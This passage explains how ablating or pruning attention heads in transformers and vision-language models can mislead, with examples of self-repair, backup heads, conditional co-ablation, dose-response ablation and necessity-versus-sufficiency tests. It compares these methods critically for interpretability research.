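Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The logit margin is less sensitive to the rescaling, because the wrong answer's logit rises too. If the margin in the example is 3, the rescaling adds only $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$ to it.

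They also traced some of the repair to individual neurons in the feed-forward layers. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, leaving $0.3x$. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Often a handful of neurons accounted for much of this repair, but different prompts involved different neurons.

Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still be useful despite self-repair. Many studies only need to sort heads into important and unimportant ones, and heads' effects differ so much that halving one often won't move a head from one group to the other. Borderline heads are the most likely to end up in the wrong group.

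### When removing a head helps the right answer

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (L10H7), which mainly stops the model from repeating itself. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which has already appeared. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The researchers estimate that this behaviour, called copy suppression, accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

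In the name task, L10H7 suppresses the right answer. The name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 lowers its score. Removing L10H7 therefore raises the right name's score, even though copy suppression reduces the model's errors overall. VisQA's gain from pruning 19 heads should be interpreted with similar caution, because heads that hurt performance on one kind of question may help on others.

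Copy suppression also produces self-repair. When a tester removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less, and "Mary" recovers some of its score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the name task to L10H7 and a similar head in the last layer. These two heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is removed, the prediction it would have lowered reaches the last layer intact, and the other head suppresses it more.

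The backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it more strongly. So the margin can recover both because some heads raise the right answer's score more and because others stop lowering it.

### Conditional co-ablation

How can a tester find backup heads that nobody has documented? Scores from the intact model are of limited use, because a backup that contributes nothing there looks the same as a head that never matters. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, measures every head twice, with the main heads on and with them off. It has five steps:

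1. Choose a primary set $\mathcal S$ of heads that seem to do the job, such as the three name movers.
2. Run the model intact and record its logits $z_\emptyset$. Run it again without the primary set and record $z_{\mathcal S}$.
3. For every other head $u$, run the model without $u$, then without both $\mathcal S$ and $u$.
4. Calculate the effect of removing $u$ in each condition, $\delta_u = z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}$ and $\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S} = z_{\mathcal S} - z_{\mathcal S\cup\{u\}}$.
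5. Rank the heads by how much the size of this effect grows,

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal E(\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S}) - \mathcal E(\delta_u).$$

The size $\mathcal E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the variance. Calculating $\mathcal E$ doesn't require the right answer.

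In the example of two heads that are each enough on their own, suppose the first is the primary set. The second head's effect is 0 with the first on and 1 with it off, so it gets a positive score. A head that matters equally in both conditions scores 0. With one primary head, the change in the effect, $\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S}-\delta_u$, is exactly the interaction term. With several primary heads, it is the sum of the interactions between $u$ and every combination of them, which the tester doesn't need to measure separately. For GPT-2 small, with 141 heads outside the primary set, this takes $2 + 2\times 141 = 284$ runs per prompt.

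Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above the other heads. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head (0.5 is chance).

| Score | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect with the name movers off | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

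The comparison somewhat favors the method of Wang and colleagues, who had picked the backups by what those heads did after the name movers were removed. A score from the intact model lacked that information. The ranking is also less accurate than 0.941 might suggest. With only 8 backups among 141 heads, a few wrongly ranked heads can fill the top of the list, and the average precision, which is sensitive to this, was 0.557.

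In a more persuasive test, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal was most similar to removing the name movers in depth, damage and overall change to the output. Using these as primary sets gave an average area of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore become more important because the name movers are missing, not merely because the model is damaged.

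They also tested whether the heads' response matters for the answer. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight heads ranked highest by the score at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the eight documented backups instead lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a lot of variation. The top-ranked heads seem to include some that compensate but were missing from the original list.

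Evidence from other tasks is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests with different primary sets and prompts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Outside the name task, the ranking is best treated as a list of heads to try next.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain self-repair differently. They argue that later components were already counteracting the component before it was removed, and that an ablation test only measures the effect of ending that opposition, because the removal doesn't activate anything.

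Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict.

Instead of switching the core off, they changed its activation gradually. Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m = \tfrac12\big(a(x)+a(x')\big)$ and difference $\Delta = a(x')-a(x)$, they set the activation to

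$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta.$$

At a dose $\lambda$ of 1, the neuron keeps its normal value. At 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the partner's value.

Every replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose, $\lambda(v) = 2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives $\lambda = 2(2-0)/(-2) = -2$, so the model receives twice the signal of a false statement rather than no signal. Because the dose depends on the prompt, the same ablation can be mild for one prompt and extreme for another, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

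At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much 81 later "directions" contributed to the right verdict. A direction is a unit smaller than a head, such as a neuron or one channel of a head's output, and 26 of the 81 belonged to attention heads. They report that the contribution of direction $r$ follows a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, since its contribution rises as the core's signal falls. A direction with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

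For example, the fitted line for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. The neuron therefore pushes against the right verdict by 0.85 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and by only 0.20 when the core is neutral ($\lambda = 0$). A test that compared only these two states would count the 0.65 difference as self-repair, even though the neuron pushes against the right verdict in both.

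Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance at those two test doses, depending on the model.

The count of 68 includes every direction that responds to the core, whether or not the response is exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly curved line predicted the half doses with about a sixth of the squared error of a straight line. However, the curvature was small and hardly changed the slopes. The straight line also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off, so it may not hold for many ordinary zero ablations. The researchers tested the four models on only one task and chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood.

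They then tested GPT-2 small on the name task, with the two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, so they can respond. Seven of the ten followed the line, all with negative slopes. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope at −0.886, followed by a backup head at −0.127. Two of the seven backup heads among the ten showed no measurable response.

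### Where the two accounts conflict

Neither Gong and colleagues' description, in which removing the name movers activates dormant backups, nor Ahmad and colleagues', in which the compensation was there all along, fits all the measurements. The backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin before the removal, so as a group they were not dormant. But that contribution favoured the right name, so it is hard to call it opposition.

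A negative slope doesn't require opposition either. Suppose a backup head adds 0.2 to the margin in the intact model and 0.5 when the name movers are neutral. Its slope is −0.3, although it supports the right answer in both cases. Released opposition describes L10H7 and Rushing and Nanda's neurons well, but it's a poor description of a head like this.

What remains in dispute is how the response depends on the amount of signal removed. McGrath and colleagues give two simple functions that help here. Let $u$ be the signal in the input, $x$ the main component's output, which normally equals $u$, and $f$ the later component's response:

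$$f_{\text{erase}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In both cases, setting $x$ to zero leaves the sum $x + f$ unchanged, so removing $x$ completely doesn't distinguish them. Halving $x$ does, because the erasing component's opposition then falls by half, whereas the repairing component switches on fully.

Conditional co-ablation compares only the two end states, and both accounts predict that a backup's effect will grow between them. Gong and colleagues report that removing more of the three name movers increased the backups' response, which suggests that the response is gradual. But the name movers differ from one another, so the removals aren't equal steps.

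Ahmad and colleagues used intermediate doses, and the heads' responses at those doses lay close to their fitted lines. This is good evidence against a switch for L10H7, whose slope is large compared with its error. Several backup heads, however, have slopes so small that many other shapes would fit their responses equally well. The experiment also left the third name mover free to compensate, which may have kept the backups' responses small.

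A better test would reduce all three name movers together in perhaps ten equal steps and measure each backup's contribution at every step on the same prompts. A linear rise from the first step would support Ahmad and colleagues, while a flat stretch followed by a jump would support the idea of a dormant backup. Backups in layer 9 would have to be left out, since they can't respond to name movers in their own layer or a later one. Finding prompts on which the name movers are weak without any intervention would also help. If the backups contribute more on those prompts by about the amount the linear trend predicts, the response is part of the model's normal operation.

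For now, a gradual response looks more likely than a switch, at least for the heads that respond most. The same precaution applies when testing heads in either case, because under both accounts removing an important head can leave the answer almost unchanged.

### Groups that matter more than their best-known members

Conditional co-ablation starts from heads that the tester already knows about. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, finds groups of heads from the model's weights, without running it on any text. Let $W$ be the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream and $R$ a matrix through which a later head reads from it. The strength of the potential connection is

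$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes, and at most 1.

Wang kept only the GPT-2 small connections that were unusually strong for their kind, then used a standard clustering method to sort the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

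To test this community, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model predicts the repeated tokens much better than the first 128, and the difference measures how well it copies. Wang then froze groups of heads at their average outputs.

| Heads frozen | Share of copying lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole community of 30 | 94.7% |
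| 30 random heads from the same layers (median of five sets) | 1.9% |

The model kept 39.2% of its copying ability without the five induction heads, so other heads must have been able to support copying. Most of those heads seem to be among the other 25 in the community, even though removing any one of the 25 alone has almost no effect. Testing only the five induction heads would have missed a large part of the mechanism.

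Wang describes the other 25 heads as redundant machinery. That is plausible, but some of them may instead supply information that any copying head needs. Freezing only the 25 would help to show which. If copying survived, the five could copy without them, whereas a large loss would mean that the five depend on them. It is also unclear whether the 25 contribute more when the five are gone or the same amount as before. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that induction heads don't show self-repair, which would favour an unchanged contribution.

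### Testing groups in an interactive tool

When removing a head changes nothing, the next step is to remove it together with other heads that might do the same job. In VisQA, these could be all the heads that link "knife" to the knife in the picture, or all the language-to-vision heads in two neighbouring layers.

If the answer survives without the group, the user can leave the group off and remove the remaining heads one at a time. For each head $u$ and group $S$, the number to look at is

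$$I(S,u) = E(S,u) - E(S) - E(u),$$

which is the interaction term with the group in place of a single head. Suppose the intact margin is 3.0. It falls to 2.6 without the group, to 2.9 without head $u$, and to 0.8 without either. The effects are 0.4, 0.1 and 2.2, so the interaction is 1.7. Tested alone, $u$ would have looked unimportant.

If the user has already switched off each of the 136 heads in VisQA's model one at a time, repeating the test with a group of four also switched off takes 133 more runs. To check that $u$ compensates for this group in particular, the user can switch off 20 random groups of four from the same layers, once with $u$ on and once with it off, which adds 40 runs. If $u$ becomes just as important after random removals, it probably matters whenever the model is damaged.

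If switching off the group removes the answer, the user should switch its heads back on one at a time, keeping the others off. A head that restores the answer by itself is sufficient, given the rest of the model. If several heads can each do this, removing heads one at a time would not have revealed any of them. If none can, the model needs at least two of them together, and the user can test pairs next.

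## What a pruning result does and does not prove about a head

A head can pass every test described so far and still not do what the tester thinks it does. For example, Huang found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal hurt copying. Three of them can't be induction heads, because they are in the first layer and an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. A tester who looked only at the effect on copying would naturally call all five induction heads.

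Huang declines to say that the five heads "compute induction", and ranks the possible claims about a head from weakest to strongest: its activity correlates with a behaviour, its output contains readable information about the task, removing it has an effect, that effect is specific to the task, and the head plays a known part in a mechanism. The strongest claim that Huang's evidence supports in GPT-2 small is that removal has an effect.

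### Claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| This answer depends on the head | Switch it off and ask the same question again | The logit margin falls by more than it does for matched random heads |
| This kind of question needs the head | Repeat the test on held-out questions, in several wordings | The margin again falls by more than it does for random heads |
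| The head carries the information that decides the answer | Copy its output into the run for a matched question with a different answer | The answer follows the copied output |
| These heads are enough | Keep only these heads and replace the output of every other one | The model answers as it did before |
| The head serves only this kind of question | Switch it off and test other abilities | The other abilities suffer no more than they do when random heads are off |
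| The head computes a particular thing | Predict how the answer will change when the head's input or attention changes | The predictions hold for new questions |

Nobody can fully establish that a head serves only one kind of question, because a dissociation rules out only the abilities tested, and nobody can test every other kind of question.

Testing a claim about what a head computes requires more than removing the head, because such a claim usually predicts only that removal will make something go wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a stricter standard called causal abstraction. By this standard, a description of a head is correct if changing a quantity in the description has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. If the description is "this head finds the object named in the question and passes on its colour", then forcing the head to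 attend to a yellow plate instead of a blue cup should change the answer from "blue" to "yellow". An answer of "no" or "wood" would count against the description, although it would still show that the answer depends on the head.

### Needed but not enough

Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, tested whether small sets of heads were necessary and whether they were sufficient. They asked three vision-language models whether one object was left or right of another, above or below it, or in front of or behind it. They ranked the heads by their effect on the answer and took the top $k$ as the set $C$. Let $\bar F_H$ be the average logit margin when only the heads in $H$ work normally and every other head's output is replaced by its mean. With $M$ for all the heads and $\emptyset$ for none, their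 score is

$$\text{faithfulness}(H) = \frac{\bar F_H - \bar F_\emptyset}{\bar F_M - \bar F_\emptyset}.$$

To test whether $C$ is necessary, they kept everything except $C$, and a score near 0 meant the model needed $C$. To test whether $C$ is sufficient, they kept only $C$, and a score near 1 meant $C$ was enough. Suppose the margin is 4 with every head on and 0 with every head averaged. If the margin falls to 0.4 without $C$, the score is 0.1, so $C$ is necessary. If the margin is 0.8 with only $C$, the score is 0.2, so $C$ is far from sufficient.

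About 1% of the heads in each model's text-generating part were necessary, or roughly 3, 8 and 12 heads in the three models. Keeping just the top-ranked heads worked only when they made up 71 to 100% of the total. The few necessary heads probably depend on many others to prepare the information they use. It is therefore fair to say that the models need these heads to tell left from right, but misleading to locate the ability in these heads alone.

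The result could be quite different for another task. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that a small minority of GPT-2 small's heads was enough to complete acronyms, as long as the output of each other head was replaced with its average.

### Moving a head's output to another question

To rank the heads, Stöhr and colleagues used pairs of pictures in which two objects had swapped places. They asked the same question about both, copied one head's output from the run on one picture into the run on the other, and measured how much the answer changed. On their recovery scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the second run now scores like the first. They kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly both times. If the model answers "left" for both pictures, it isn't using the difference between them, so copying a head's output could not reveal how it uses that difference.

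The highest-scoring head in Gemma3-4B reached 1.0, meaning its output alone was enough to reverse the answer. Only the objects' positions differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that the head carries information about them. But it doesn't show that the head is sufficient in the sense used above, because all the other heads were still working. The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a sufficient component as one that produces the behaviour when only that component is active, but recommends testing it by copying its output into an otherwise complete run. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns that recovery in such a run does not prove that the chosen heads are a sufficient network on their own.

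Copying and removal can also identify different heads. Gupta and colleagues studied a table-reading transformer with three heads per layer. Among the heads numbered 2, removal had its largest effect in the first layer and copying had its largest effect six layers later.

No head in the vision encoders, which first process the picture, had a recovery score noticeably above zero. But the models need these encoders to locate the objects. Most likely, many heads there carry overlapping information, so moving the output of one makes little difference.

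Copying is more demanding when the two questions require different operations rather than different answers. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tried this with three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to add or subtract clock times. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a set of five heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on this task and by at most 0.486 on any other. For the leading head of the five, restoring its normal output over the words of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. A simple classifier could also identify the kind of task in the prompt from the outputs of such heads.

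All this evidence still does not prove that the head causes the model to add. Quirke tested this by copying the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the answer that addition would give by 1.209 nats, but copying from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338 nats. The gain therefore had nothing to do with addition, and the head was passing on something general about the prompt.

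Quirke fully tested about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task and found no head that cleanly transferred an operation. This doesn't prove that no such head exists, because the method could be missing real cases. It detected some known transferable states when Quirke inserted them into prompts that left the task open, but in a small transformer trained for the purpose, it worked in only one of three training runs. The leading head for clock times is also in the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, so it was an unlikely place to find a decision to add.

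### Shorts and a hair dryer

The question "Is the person wearing shorts?" is VisQA's clearest case of heads that seem to do what their attention maps suggest. When Jaunet and colleagues switched off the four heads in the first language-to-vision layer, the answer changed from "yes", which is rare for this kind of question, to "no", the most frequent answer. Attention also became more even in some of the vision-to-language heads that follow. One expert had said that a model without a good link between words and boxes at this point "might exploit dataset biases", and the change to "no" seems to support this.

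However, any damage large enough to change the answer was almost certain to confirm the prediction, because the only natural alternative to "yes" is "no", which is also the most frequent answer. The more even attention in later heads shows that the pruning affected them, but not what information they lost.

The test would be much more informative with a second photograph, of a person in long trousers. The margin is the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The table gives invented margins for two ways pruning could change the answer to "no".

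| | Person in shorts | Person in trousers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 2 | −4 | 6 |
| Pruning makes the model favour "no" | −1 | −7 | 6 |
| Pruning removes the information about shorts | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both pruned models answer "no" to both photographs, but we can distinguish them by the difference between each model's margins for the two photographs. If the difference stays at 6, the model still distinguishes shorts from trousers, and pruning has only biased it toward "no". If it falls to 0, the information no longer reaches the answer. Matched controls would still be necessary, because removing four other heads might block the same information.

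Without any evidence from the picture, the most frequent answer is the best guess, so a model that falls back on a common answer after pruning may have lost exactly the information that the pruned heads supplied. The fallback shows what the model does when information is missing, but the tester needs other evidence to show which heads supplied it.

The hair dryer case differs because the model had many answers to choose from. The model's wrong answer, "remote-control", is not among the ten most common answers to that question in the training data. Pruning the heads that had picked out a television and a knob changed the answer to "cell phone", which is more frequent. Jaunet and colleagues take this as confirmation that the heads had pushed the model towards "remote-control".

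The change fits their explanation, and pruning evidently didn't damage the model badly, since a cell phone is still something a person might hold. But they don't report the scores. If "remote-control" had been only slightly ahead of "cell phone", pruning almost any heads could have reversed the order. Deleting the television and knob from the list of detected objects, with all the heads left on, would help test the explanation. If the answer again became "cell phone", two different interventions would point to the same cause. If it stayed "remote-control", the heads must have been contributing something other than those two objects.

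### When vision heads go missing

*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar fallback in a newer model, PaliGemma-3B. The researchers ranked the model's heads by how strongly each attended to the image and suppressed the top ones. They report that captions began to rely on generic language, and that answers more often named a common kind of object instead of the one in the picture. They used a second vision-language model to judge whether each output was accurate.

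| Heads suppressed | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Pruning clearly made the captions worse, but the model answered questions correctly exactly as often without 20 of its most visual heads as with them. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that removing these heads measurably degrades accuracy, though their figures support this only for captions. With 100 to 200 examples, the rise in answer accuracy from 68% to 72% is 4 to 8 answers and could easily be chance.

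They don't report suppressing random heads, so the worse captions could come from general damage to the model. It is also unclear how many heads they suppressed, because the method description lists trials with 5, 20 and 50 heads while the scores are for 5, 10 and 20. The observation about generic language is believable and agrees with the shorts case, but it is weak evidence about what these particular heads do. Kadir and Sonntag compared relevant and irrelevant pictures and included matched random heads, which is a better design for this question.

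### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists have long studied the brain by looking at what people and animals can no longer do after part of it is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the same approach on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

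Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it happens to need one of those functions at the wrong moment. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". These results would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

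If pruning a head makes the model worse at questions about shorts but not at questions about trains, the head may still do something unrelated to clothing, such as separating small overlapping boxes. More questions about shorts would confirm that the model needs the head for them, but would not correct a description of it as a clothing head.

The experiment also has a weakness familiar from tests on heads. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on instead of removing it, so some games may have failed because of a false signal rather than a missing function. This resembles the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

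Jonas and Kording think it would have helped to know in advance that processors contain adders, and that lesion experiments would be far more meaningful if the experimenter could control exactly which code the chip was running. Someone who can type questions into a model has part of that control. Two questions that differ in a single word come closer to isolating one operation than two video games do, although the user still can't choose which operations the model performs.

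### Causes that removal misses

Philosophers have a related objection, that a removal test can overlook causes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that interpretability research relies on a counterfactual theory of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at once, and either would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Similarly, if two heads each supply the whole answer, pruning either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, and the test misses both.

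Philosophers call it preemption when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Mueller compares this to backup heads and says that simple ablation would find the first cause but not the backup. That seems to overstate what ablation can find, because the bottle would break without Suzy's rock too. If a backup head compensated completely, removing the main head would leave the answer unchanged, and the test would find neither head. Testers find main heads in practice because self-repair is usually partial.

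The other problem Mueller raises is that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. In a transformer, one head might raise the score of a wrong answer and a later head might respond by lowering it. The right answer then depends on the later head, whose behavior depends on the earlier one. Yet removing the earlier head does not change the answer, because the error and its correction disappear together. A tester who looks only at the answer therefore won't find out what the later head was responding to.

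Measuring a head's effect on another part of the model instead of on the answer can therefore help. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M, a small language model, for a learned feature that helps it continue numbered lists. A search based on the model's answer had found the feature but not where it came from. When Mueller used the feature's activity as the outcome, the search also found earlier features that detected particular numbers and increasing sequences.

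These objections have limits, some of which Mueller concedes. Causes in a neural network often add up, so each has a measurable effect even when several are present. As of 2024, no one had shown a large language model with components that were fully redundant at the same moment. Mueller also examines rival theories of causation and concludes that the counterfactual one is still the most useful for neural networks, where an experimenter can change any value. Mueller recommends intervening in more ways, by removing heads in combination and by inserting strong activity into a normally quiet head.

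Kadem and Zheng defend removal on similar grounds. Switching a head off can settle whether it influences the answer, which an attention map cannot. They accept that heads interact, so a head's importance may depend on which others are present. Their defence is convincing about influence, but Jonas and Kording object to inferring what a head is for from the fact that the answer depends on it, and removal alone cannot justify that inference.

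### When a head is the wrong unit

All these tests depend on the assumption that a head is a sensible unit to remove. *Position* (2026), a paper on unstated assumptions in interpretability, gives a similar example in which researchers removed single neurons and took for granted that these were the right causal units. The model's design sets the boundaries between heads, and there is no particular reason to expect training to give each head exactly one job.

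In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for units smaller than a head by training a substitute for each attention layer. The substitute is made of thousands of tiny heads, each of which can write in only one direction in the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 tiny heads replace the 12 heads of a layer, and only 64 can be active at any token. Because so few are active, each tends to have a narrow function, such as predicting the second part of a last name that appeared earlier.

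They then calculated how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each tiny head's output. About half of the tiny heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three, and an eighth from more than three. The main text gives the share that came from several heads as about 25%, but by these counts it is about half.

One tiny head, which predicts a repeated "you", is split almost equally between two attention heads in the same layer. Removing either one would leave about half of the tiny head's contribution in place. The model might still predict "you", which would lead the tester to underestimate both attention heads.

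Heads with several functions cause the opposite problem. He and colleagues cite earlier work on "successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The same heads also help with acronyms, copying, and comparing numbers. Removing one would disturb all of these, so testing only days of the week would give much too narrow a picture of what the head does.

An example from Llama-3.1-8B shows how specific these smaller units can be. When the model processes "36+62=", three of them pass on information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Removing an ordinary head that contained several such units could show that the model needs the head for addition, but not that the head works by combining rough clues.

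The tiny heads aren't necessarily the model's true units either. They were trained to imitate each layer while using as few of them as possible, and in one comparison the imitation left about 11% of the variation in the layer's output unexplained. Different training settings could lead to a different division of work among them. The results are therefore better evidence that jobs and heads often don't match than that the tiny heads are the model's real parts. Since half of the tiny heads came mainly from one original head, removing whole heads will often be a reasonable approximation.

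Testers can also intervene on part of a head's output. Stöhr and colleagues calculated, for each of their necessary heads, the direction $v$ that separates its average output for "left" from its average for "right". They then changed the output $h$ to

$$h + \alpha\,\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v,$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the output already leaned towards "left", this made it lean further. Accuracy on questions about position rose by 1.4, 6.5 and 7.9 points in the three models, without harming their answers to general questions. Exaggerating the lean can help only if it usually points the right way, so this is better evidence about what the heads carry than removal could give.

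When testing a smaller unit, such as a direction, a tester could mistake a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use for the model's own mechanism. Part of a direction can vary with the answer even though later layers ignore it. Another part may normally stay constant, but later layers would use it if it changed. Copying a value along this direction changes the constant part, which then changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Quirke cites, call this route a dormant pathway.

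### Stored knowledge and lost abilities

Pruning a head can stop a model from naming the capital of France even if the head doesn't store the capital. The feed-forward layers may have produced "Paris" at the position of "France", and the head may only have moved it to the end of the sentence. Pruning the head would have the same effect on the answer whether it stored the fact or moved it.

Research on model editing gives another reason for caution. Causal tracing disrupts the input and restores parts of the model one by one to see which bring a fact back. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that Hase and colleagues found that where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. If the fact were simply stored there, that layer should have been the best one to edit. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims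 to Generalise* (2026) likewise argues that patching experiments do not justify statements such as "layer 5 encodes location". They show what happened under a particular intervention on particular inputs.

A wrong answer after pruning does not mean that the model has permanently lost the ability. In VisQA, pruning applies only to the next run and leaves the weights untouched, so the ability returns when the user switches the heads back on. Even with a head off, the model may answer correctly if the question is worded differently. When Bair and colleagues removed one head from Llama-3.2-3B, the model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell to about chance, but the head seems to have helped the model handle the test's format, so the knowledge may well have survived.

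Deleting the head from the model's files would remove it permanently, but the model could still regain the lost ability. Voita and colleagues saw functions move to surviving heads while a pruned model continued to train. To claim that an ability was gone, a tester would have to delete the head, ask questions in several formats, train the model briefly on related examples, and find that it relearned the ability no faster than a model that had never had it would learn it.
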